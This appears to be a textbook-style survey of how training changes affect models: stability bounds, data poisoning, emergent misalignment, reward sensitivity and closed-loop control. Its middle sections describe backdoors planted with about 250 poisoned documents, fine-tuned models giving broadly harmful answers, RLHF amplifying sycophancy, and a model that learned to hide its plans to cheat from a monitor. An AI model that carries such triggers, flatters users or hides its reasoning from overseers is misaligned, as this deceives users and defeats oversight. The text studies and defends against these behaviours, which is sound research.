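| Non-convex, between 0 and 1 | At most c/t at step t, never increasing | 1 + αβ | (1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(βc + 1)) × T^(βc/(βc + 1)) |

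In the strongly convex case, each update is a contraction, so earlier differences shrink and the bound doesn't depend on how long training lasts. This version also projects the weights back into a bounded region after each step. In the convex case, differences persist but don't grow.

In the non-convex case, which includes neural networks, updates can expand differences. The proof then relies on the two runs being identical until training uses the changed example. With n training examples, the chance that this happens within the first t steps is at most t/n. The runs therefore usually separate later, when the steps are smaller and expand the difference less.

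### When the stability bound becomes vacuous

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, two losses can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. With n = 50,000 training examples, a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and strong convexity of m = 0.01, the bound is 2/(0.01 × 50,000) = 0.004, however long training lasts. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and the step size is a constant 0.1, each pass through the data adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the bound, which reaches 1 after five passes.

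The non-convex bound depends heavily on β. With c = 1, it takes these values:

| β | After one pass | After ten passes | Reaches 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 6,250 passes |
| 10 | 0.44 | 3.6 | 2.5 passes |

Even these figures are optimistic, because c = 1 forces the step size down to 0.00002 by the end of the first pass. The ResNet-20 in Kwok and colleagues' experiment had a step size of about 0.05 halfway through its 25,000 steps, which requires a c of more than 600. When βc is that large, the formula is close to T/n, the number of passes, which was 64 for their network. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks don't have, and step sizes that never increase, which rules out the usual warm-up.

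Hardt and colleagues show that several common techniques improve the constants. Weight decay with strength μ replaces β with β − μ, and capping the length of the gradients caps L. But a typical weight decay, such as the 0.0005 that Summers and Dinneen used, barely changes a β of 10.

Later work has extended the theory to more realistic training. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and is used to train most image networks. It cites a 2021 analysis by Richards and Kuzborskij of gradient descent on shallow networks. A useful bound for a deep network with ordinary step sizes would still need a different kind of proof. Hardt and colleagues bound the difference in loss by bounding the distance between the two networks' weights, but Kwok and colleagues' experiments show that this distance becomes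 large even when the networks perform equally well. Uniform stability requires only that the average losses be similar, so a deep network's training may be stable in that sense even though Hardt and colleagues' proof can't show it.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion of harmful examples into training data. Researchers used to describe an attack's strength as the percentage of the data that was poisoned, because they assumed that more clean data would dilute the poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption.

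The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. These documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. In this case, the behaviour was producing gibberish. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings.

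The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

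Stability theory gives no reason to expect a larger dataset to dilute the effect of a changed example here. For a convex loss, one pass through the data and a constant step size α, the bound of Hardt and colleagues is 2L²α for each changed example, whatever the size of the dataset. Each example gets one step, and convexity alone doesn't make later steps undo it. Strong convexity does, because it pulls the weights back, and its bound shrinks as the dataset size n grows. In these bounds, dilution therefore requires later steps to undo the effect of earlier ones. Language models satisfy neither assumption, so this is only an analogy.

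Further training can weaken the effects of poisoned data. When Souly and colleagues continued training a poisoned model on clean text, another backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, gradually weakened. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured the effect of later training on a different kind of poison, which made models favour one of two named entities. At a poisoning rate of 0.1% of tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, reduced the difference to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original effect. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters retained less than 15% of the effect.

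The gibberish backdoor is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones, such as harmful actions by an agent, would take more examples. Their result is strong evidence against judging the risk by the percentage of training data that is poisoned, but 250 examples is not a universal threshold.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The poisoned models learned the behaviour in their poisoned documents, but fine-tuning can also change behaviour that appears nowhere in the new data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated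 to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

In their controls, fine-tuning on secure code had no similar effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user's request explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Since the insecure code was the same with and without such a request, the context must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to imply.

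Other teams have reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports, at rates of up to 40% in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The effect doesn't depend on prior training to follow instructions or behave safely, since Betley and colleagues also found it in a model that had received none. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that number sequences written by a misaligned model can also pass on misalignment.

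How strong the effect is depends a great deal on the model and the measurement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a behaviour's rate rises from r to r′, their score is

(r′ − r)/(1 − r),

the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. To exclude behaviour that the training data had taught directly, they removed test questions from the same subject area.

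Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to size, whereas earlier studies had mostly found stronger effects in larger models. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Fine-tuning adjusted attention in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, which may have limited its effect. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between runs.

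The usual eight-question test can miss a lot. After training on the insecure-code dataset, the eight models averaged 0.00 on those questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18 on the broader measure. Low rates of misaligned answers can also be hard to attribute to malicious data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences and classified 4.5% to 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned, compared with a published rate of 4.0% for malicious code. But ordinary fine-tuning alone doesn't seem to cause misaligned answers. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, the scores stayed near zero.

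Researchers still disagree about why the effect is so broad. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one explanation from earlier work, which is that a generally misaligned model fits the narrow data with a lower loss than a model that misbehaves only on the narrow task, and is also a more stable solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions. They found no strong runs that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. They also found that a model's internal activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If that holds up, a developer could identify before training which questions are most likely to get misaligned answers.

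### Training on separate partitions and voting

One kind of guarantee against changes to the training data holds however unstable training is. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training set into k partitions, assigning each example by a fixed rule that depends only on that example. They train one classifier on each partition and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote. An inserted or deleted example affects only one partition, so it can change only one vote. Even if every classifier followed the odd-or-even rule from the start of this section, an inserted example could reverse only one vote.

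The certificate has the same form as a certified radius, with distance measured as the number of insertions and deletions that turn one dataset into the other. Each insertion or deletion can move one vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2, so the prediction stays the same as long as the number of changes is less than half the lead. With 100 classifiers and a vote of 70 to 20, the lead is 50, so the certificate covers 24 changes, and a 25th could produce a tie. Replacing or editing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

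The argument requires retraining to produce exactly the same classifiers on the unaffected partitions. Because a single bit can matter so much, the developer has to fix the random seeds and use deterministic arithmetic, which Summers and Dinneen found slowed training by about 15%.

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Certifying 500 insertions takes more than 1,000 classifiers, so each one learned from fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training digits on average. So few examples are enough for handwritten digits but not for photographs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, voting over partitions is within a constant factor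 of the best possible defence, provided that the classifiers need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

Variants of the method use the data more efficiently. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses smaller partitions and uses each one to train several classifiers. Levine and Feizi also have a version for attacks that change only labels, in which every classifier learns from all the images but uses the labels of only one partition.

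*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee extends to backdoors. An input with a trigger is certified in the same way as any other input, so the poison can't change its predicted class. But if the trigger would make a model trained on clean data misclassify the input, the certificate guarantees only that the poisoned model will predict the same wrong class.

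This approach is impractical for language models. Protecting a prediction against 250 inserted documents takes at least 501 models, even if all of them agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model among 501 models would leave each with about 0.5 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, rather than 13 billion. Every prediction would also require running all 501 models.

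Counting changed examples is also the wrong measure for emergent misalignment, because the secure and insecure versions of the coding dataset differ in all 6,000 answers. No vote could certify that a model's output would stay the same if one version replaced the other, so a developer who fine-tunes on narrow data has to test the finished model on unrelated questions.

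## Testing sensitivity to rewards and human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for each, instead of copying examples. The reward may come from a program that checks answers or from a second model trained on human judgements. Both make mistakes, so developers need to know how much a small change in the reward would change the trained model's behaviour. A tight Lipschitz bound limits how much the best achievable score can change, but the model's behaviour can still change a lot.

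### The best value and the best policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The value of an action is the total discounted reward if the model takes that action and then follows the best policy. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. If no reward changes by more than δ, no value can change by more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which sums to δ/(1 − γ). The values, as a function of the rewards, therefore have a Lipschitz bound of 1/(1 − γ) in the maximum norm. The bound is tight because adding δ to every reward changes every value by exactly δ/(1 − γ).

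Suppose a model makes a single choice between two actions with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, so γ has no effect. If the second reward rises by 0.02, to 1.01, the best policy switches from always taking the first action to always taking the second. The best value rises by only 0.01, well within the bound. An even smaller change is enough to switch the policy if the rewards start closer together, so the map from rewards to best policies has no Lipschitz constant.

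The gap between the two best actions works like a classifier's margin. Each value can move by δ/(1 − γ), so the best action stays the same as long as

δ < (1 − γ) · gap/2.

In the example, this guarantees that the choice stays the same if both rewards change by less than 0.005. The limit is much smaller when choices have long-term consequences. If one choice commits the model to a reward of 1 at every step and the other to 0.9999, then with γ = 0.99 their values are 100 and 99.99. The gap is again 0.01, but changing the per-step rewards by 0.00005 in opposite directions now produces a tie.

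The model that switches actions loses only 0.01 under the original reward. More generally, if two rewards differ by at most δ everywhere, the best policy for one loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) under the other. The jump is therefore harmless if the reward measures everything that matters. But if the first action corrects a user's mistake and the second agrees with it, the nearly equal rewards don't reflect an important difference between the actions.

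### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. Entropy regularisation adds the entropy, multiplied by a temperature τ, to the total reward that training maximises. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/τ), so it changes smoothly with the reward. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if no reward changes by more than δ, the probability of any set of actions changes by at most δ/(2τ(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor.

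The table applies this to the choice between the two actions.

| Temperature | Probability of first action, before | After | Lipschitz bound for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 500 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the bound allows the probability to change by 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, and the actual change is 0.05. At a temperature of 0.001, the bound allows a change of 10, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1.

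A high temperature makes the policy stable but leads it to choose worse actions. Suppose a language model picks one of 50,000 tokens, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, it picks the best token only 0.3% of the time. Raising this to 99% requires lowering the temperature to about 0.032, which roughly triples the Lipschitz bound.

Developers of language models usually penalise the distance from the starting model instead. They measure this distance by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. If we treat a whole answer as one action, the best policy is

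new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/τ),

where τ is now the strength of the penalty. Answers that were very unlikely at the start stay unlikely unless their rewards are high. The Lipschitz bound of 1/(2τ) still holds, because the old probabilities only add fixed amounts to the scores inside the softmax.

### What *The Policy Cliff* proves and what it interprets

Xu proves that, without regularisation, the best policy changes continuously with the reward if every situation has a single best action under the current reward and all rewards close to it. When the number of actions is finite, as with tokens, the policy therefore stays the same as the reward changes, until it jumps to a different action.

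If several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can cause a large jump in the policy. The proof slightly raises the value of one tied action, then works backwards to find a reward that produces the new values. Raising the value by h requires changing the reward by at most (1 + γ)h. A policy that had chosen evenly among ten tied actions now always takes the one with the raised value, so 90% of its probability moves.

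Xu argues that ties are common in language models, because a reward for the final answer alone gives the same score to every line of reasoning that reaches it. Jumps may be rarer in other settings. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) reports that small changes to a task usually change the best policy gradually, with only occasional jumps. Its experiments used simulated robots and games, and a robot can adjust a force gradually, while a language model has to choose between separate tokens.

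Xu also uses the theory to explain several published experiments, but none of them tests the theorems.

| Observation | Xu's explanation | Why it doesn't test the theorems |
|---|---|---|
| A model penalised for revealing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat learned to hide its plans | The penalty made hidden cheating the best policy | The size of the reward change is unknown |
| Training Qwen2.5-7B to reason raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 28.4%, but the share of answers meeting all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5% | The reward ignored the constraints | It compares a model before and after training, not two similar rewards |
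| Training on human feedback raised people's ratings by 9.4 points, while true performance fell by 1.8 | The reward favoured persuasive answers | The same |

The last two explanations are plausible, but they require only that the reward leave something out, not that a small change in the reward have a large effect.

Xu's own experiment comes closer to testing sensitivity to rewards. Two versions of a 72-billion-parameter model were trained on the same data and differed only in a slight change to one of three reward models, yet their scores on safety and human-values tests differed widely. A third version, trained after about 200 ambiguous prompts were removed, also scored differently. But the paper doesn't report the size of the reward change or any results from repeated runs with the same rewards. Since changing one bit of one weight can make two training runs diverge, the differences in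 scores may be ordinary variation between runs. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic empirical validation.

The training included a KL penalty, but its strength was only 0.001. By the formula above, the Lipschitz bound places no limit on how much the policy can change once a reward changes by more than 0.002.

### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. The limit of 2δ/(1 − γ) also applies to regret, but only if the learned reward is within δ of the true reward for every action. Developers usually measure a reward model's average error on a set of sample answers, and that average can be tiny even when a few answers have large errors.

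Suppose almost all of a model's answers deserve a reward of 0.5 and get it. One answer in 10,000 deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001. Yet as the KL penalty weakens, the optimal policy's probability of giving one of these wrongly rewarded answers approaches 1.

| Penalty strength τ | KL divergence from starting model | Share of bad answers | Learned reward | True reward |
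|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.5% | 0.507 | 0.493 |
| 0.05 | 5.7 | 69% | 0.844 | 0.156 |
| 0.025 | 9.2 | almost 100% | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The reward model is the same in every row, but its errors become serious once the policy moves far enough from the starting model to produce answers that the reward model overrates. Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 does little damage, but halving it again to 0.05 raises the share of bad answers from 1.5% to 69%.

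*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that no learning method can avoid this in the worst case. For every method, some true reward forces a regret of the order of

√(C × average squared error),

where C describes how poorly the data cover the answers that a policy might choose. In the example, a policy that gives only bad answers produces them 10,000 times as often as the starting model does. With C = 10,000, the formula gives √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which is the reward model's error on those answers.

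Best-of-N keeps C small. It draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so no answer can become more than N times as likely. With N = 16, the bad answers appear 0.16% of the time. As N grows, the guarantee depends more on rare errors. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the regret by an amount that grows with the largest reward error. In the paper's experiment with a weak reward model, choosing randomly among the N answers, with higher-reward answers more likely to be chosen, reduced the damage.

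These worst cases require the errors to fall on particular answers. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) added random errors to nine tables of outcomes and found that an upper bound on regret, based on the correlation between estimated and true scores, was 31 to 180 times the actual regret. Once the errors were well below the smallest gap between options, the regret became exponentially small. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that if the best action usually leads by a clear margin, a low average squared error limits how often the model picks another action. A reward model that systematically favours one kind of answer is therefore more dangerous than one with random errors of the same average size.

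### How a small preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the KL formula to work out when training on human feedback makes it worse. Agreement becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward/τ) among the starting model's answers. Under a strong penalty, this happens when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common, even if correcting answers have a higher average reward.

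The effect is largest when the starting model is close to evenly split between agreeing and correcting. If agreeing gets 0.1 more reward than correcting and τ = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed half the time then agrees 73% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time rises to only 2.7%.

To find out how common such reward gaps are, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the questions. Increasing N in best-of-N selection made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the others, which supports the predicted direction of the change. But the researchers instructed the model to agree with or correct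 the user, so the proportion of questions on which agreement scores higher may be different for answers given without those instructions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a possible real case. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

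The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

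This explanation matches the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, but the published evidence can't confirm it. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that they may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. OpenAI published neither the weights of the reward signals nor a comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. We also don't know whether the combined reward changed only slightly. A large change could have produced the same behaviour gradually, so the episode is not evidence of a jump between nearly tied policies.

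How the tests failed is better documented. OpenAI's evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If those ratings favoured answers that agreed with the user, the trial would have favoured them too.

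### Changing the labels and retraining

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) provides a template for testing a training process directly. The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to label which of two answers was better, and treated its labels as the truth. They then flipped a chosen share of the labels, trained a 770-million-parameter model on the result, and repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the large reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

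When fewer than 30% of labels were flipped, flipping another ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Strengthening the KL penalty didn't help, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves but can't recover the information that the flips removed.

Flipping preference labels at random is a mild test because it weakens a preference without reversing it. If people prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels reduces this to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. With enough data, the majority preference stays the same for any rate of random flips below 50%. Far fewer flips can reverse a preference if they all favour one kind of answer. For example, if answers that correct the user beat answers that agree in 55 of 100 comparisons, flipping six of those 55 labels reverses the result.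 Random label noise, like random noise added to an image, can miss the direction in which the system is most sensitive. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that real labelling errors depend on the example instead of occurring at a fixed rate.

The reward model's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing behaviour. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly flipping labels hardly affected accuracy over a wide range of flip rates, although the reward model's predictions moved towards 50–50. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flipped labels for which of two preferences was stronger. One method's test accuracy rose slightly as the noise increased, but its win rate was lower once the labels were random. Average reward is no better. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the difference between the learned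 and true rewards as separate from sampling error, so testing more prompts doesn't remove it.

The share of changed labels doesn't predict the effect either. In *RLTHF* (2025), reversing the 25% of labels that a reward model disagreed with raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on one dataset, but reversing 20% on another raised it only from 59.4% to 60.2%.

A developer can run the test as follows:

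1. Choose behaviours that the reward doesn't measure directly, such as agreement with false statements or failure to follow a requested format.
2. Train several models on the original labels with different random seeds, and record how much each behaviour varies.
3. Flip 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the labels at random. In separate datasets, flip the same shares in favour of a suspected bias, such as agreement.
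4. Retrain both the reward model and the policy on each dataset, with several seeds and the same starting model, prompts and KL penalty.
5. Compare the behaviours on the same test prompts, and look for sudden changes between neighbouring flip rates.
6. Repeat with a weaker and a stronger KL penalty.

As with changes to the training data, a difference is evidence of an effect only if it exceeds the variation between runs. If the rate of agreement with false statements has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, four runs on each dataset are enough to show that a rise from 20% to 30% is unlikely to be due to chance.

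Retraining a large model this many times takes a lot of compute. A lighter first check is to retrain only the reward models and use each one to pick among the same stored answers from the starting model. If the chosen answers already differ in behaviour at N = 16, full training may well amplify the difference. If they don't, the check is inconclusive, because full training can produce answers too rare to appear among the stored ones.

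If the test reveals a bias and the developer corrects the reward, they need to measure the whole set of behaviours again. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation towards others. For example, a model penalised for long answers could earn the same reward through formatting.

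## Testing a model that acts in a closed loop

A model that controls something affects its own later inputs. If a robot's policy moves an arm slightly too far, the next camera image shows the arm in a slightly different place, and the policy chooses its next action from that image. The error can shrink or grow at every step. A tester has to examine the policy together with the system it controls to find out which, because a policy that is stable with one system can be unstable with another.

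### Why the policy's own constant is the wrong quantity

Let x(t) be a machine's distance from its target at step t, and suppose the machine drifts away unless something corrects it:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),

where u(t) is the policy's action. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Its Lipschitz constant | Closed loop | A difference after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | 0 | x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) | About 9,100 times as large |
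| u = −x | 1 | x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) | About 10⁻³⁵ of its original size |
| u = x | 1 | x(t+1) = 2.2x(t) | About 10¹⁷ times as large |

The first policy ignores its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, the smallest possible, yet errors still grow about 9,100-fold. The other two policies, u = x and u = −x, both have a constant of 1, but u = x makes errors grow faster while u = −x makes them shrink. A bound based only on the policy's constant has to add it to the machine's own factor, which allows errors to grow by a factor of 1.2 + 1 = 2.2 per step. That bound is exact for u = x, but for u = −x it is 11 times the actual factor of 0.2.

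Making a policy less sensitive can even rule out stability. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is at most 0.2, it can't reduce the machine's factor of 1.2 below 1, so differences never shrink. To shrink them, the policy has to react strongly enough and in the right direction.

### Temporary growth in a stable loop

Now let the closed loop have two state variables:

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) + 10x₂(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.9x₂(t)

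The matrix of this loop is [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]]. Both of its eigenvalues are 0.9, so every difference eventually shrinks toward zero. But an initial difference of 1 in x₂ produces a difference of 10t · 0.9^(t−1) in x₁ after t steps.

| Steps | Difference in x₁ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 5 | 32.8 |
| 10 | 38.7 |
| 20 | 27.0 |
| 50 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

The difference grows about 39-fold before it shrinks, and it stays above its original size for more than 60 steps. A real machine may hit a wall or a joint limit in that time.

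Repeated errors are a bigger problem. Under a contraction with constant 0.9, an error of size e at every step accumulates to at most 10e. This loop also has a long-run rate of 0.9, but the same error in x₂ accumulates to 1,000e in x₁ because each new error grows before it decays.

### Lyapunov exponents and recurrent networks

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average growth rate of a very small difference over a long run. The estimate after t steps is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the current difference to the initial one, divided by t, and it approaches λ as t increases. Differences grow if λ is positive and shrink if it is negative. For the one-variable machine, λ is 0.18 with u = 0 and −1.6 with u = −x. For the two-variable loop, λ is −0.11, but the estimate is +0.37 after 10 steps and still only −0.04 after 100.

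In a nonlinear loop, the growth factor depends on the state, and the exponent is the average of its logarithm over the states the loop visits. Suppose a loop doubles differences in one region and multiplies them by 0.3 in another. If it spends half its time in each, differences shrink by a factor of √(2 × 0.3) = 0.77 per step on average, although the loop's Lipschitz constant is at least 2. If it spends three quarters of its time in the first region, differences grow by a factor of 1.24 per step on average. A change in operating conditions can therefore make a stable loop unstable even if the policy stays the same.

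The state can stay within a bounded range even when the exponent is positive. In that case, which mathematicians call chaos, two runs that start close together separate until they are about as far apart as any two unrelated runs.

A recurrent network also contains a loop, since it computes each new internal state from the previous one and the next input. The effect of an early state on a late one is the product of the Jacobians of the steps in between. To compute gradients, training multiplies by the same matrices, transposed and in reverse order. If differences grow at an exponential rate of 0.1 per step, a gradient that passes back through 100 steps can grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At a rate of −0.1, it shrinks by the same factor, so the network learns almost nothing from early inputs. These problems, called exploding and vanishing gradients, make recurrent networks hard to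 train.

### The small-gain condition

The simplest guarantee for a loop does use the policy's Lipschitz constant, K. It also needs the gain G of the controlled system, which limits how much a change to the whole sequence of actions can change the whole sequence of states. Compare two runs that start from the same state, and suppose something disturbs the actions in one of them. Write Δd for the disturbance, Δu for the total difference in actions and Δx for the difference in states, each measured over the whole run. Then

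‖Δx‖ ≤ G‖Δu‖ and ‖Δu‖ ≤ K‖Δx‖ + ‖Δd‖.

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

‖Δx‖ ≤ G‖Δd‖ / (1 − GK),

provided that GK is below 1. This proviso is the small-gain condition. It ensures that a disturbance comes back smaller each time it goes round the loop.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A machine that follows x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) has a gain of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so a policy meets the condition if its Lipschitz constant is below 0.5. This limit can't be raised if the direction of the policy's response is unknown, because under u(t) = 0.5x(t) differences never shrink. But u(t) = −1.4x(t) gives x(t+1) = −0.9x(t), which is stable even though the policy's constant is almost three times the limit.

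The condition accepts no policy for the machine with the factor 1.2, because that machine has no finite gain on its own. A common solution is to start with a simple controller that is known to work, such as u = −x, and let a learned policy add a correction. The machine and controller together have a factor of 0.2 and a gain of 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so any correction with a Lipschitz constant below 0.8 is safe. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes small-gain certificates for this arrangement as generally conservative. For example, a correction of −1.1x fails the test although it gives a stable loop factor of −0.9.

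### Contraction in a suitable metric

A less conservative approach is to analyse the loop directly. Barbara and colleagues call a system contracting if any two runs with the same inputs satisfy

difference after t steps ≤ β · αᵗ · initial difference,

with α below 1. The number β, the overshoot, allows for temporary growth. This is a form of incremental stability, which compares two arbitrary runs instead of asking whether one run settles at a known resting point. Barbara and colleagues argue that learned policies need the incremental kind because they have to work in conditions that training didn't cover.

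One step of the two-variable loop can multiply a Euclidean difference by 10, so the loop isn't a contraction in the Euclidean norm. It is a contraction in the norm √(x₁² + (100x₂)²), which counts x₂ a hundred times as heavily as x₁. In this norm, each step multiplies differences by at most 0.951. The weighted norm is between 1 and 100 times the Euclidean one, so after t steps Euclidean differences are at most 100 × 0.951ᵗ times their initial size. After ten steps, this bound is a factor of 61, and the true maximum is 39.

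The weighting can vary with the state, in which case it is called a contraction metric. According to *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, such a metric exists exactly when differences between runs eventually shrink exponentially. So if a loop is stable in this sense, some metric proves it, and the practical difficulty is finding that metric. The paper describes training a neural network to represent it.

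The same metric has to work at every step. If a loop alternates between the matrix above and its transpose, differences can grow about tenfold per step, even though each matrix is stable on its own. A tester who checks the eigenvalues at each state separately would miss this growth.

A designer can also build contraction into a network. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) introduced a recurrent network that consists of a linear system connected in a loop with a fixed nonlinear function. At each step the network solves an equation in which the hidden values appear on both sides:

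w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b),

where x is the internal state, u the input and σ the activation function. As in the reparameterised layers of a 1-Lipschitz network, formulas for the matrices enforce the limits throughout training, in this case both contraction and a chosen Lipschitz bound. This protects against a known weakness: *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (Manchester, Revay and Wang, 2021) warns that recurrent networks can otherwise be extremely fragile.

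But a contracting policy can still form an unstable loop with the system it controls, as u = 0 did. Barbara and colleagues avoid this by using a model of the machine to predict the next measurement and giving the learned network only the difference between prediction and measurement, which they call a surprise. For the machine with the factor 1.2, the model predicts 1.2x + u. If the model is exact, the surprise contains only outside disturbances, so the network's output never feeds back into its input. With u = −x as the basic controller, adding any stable network then keeps the loop stable, however large the network's Lipschitz constant.

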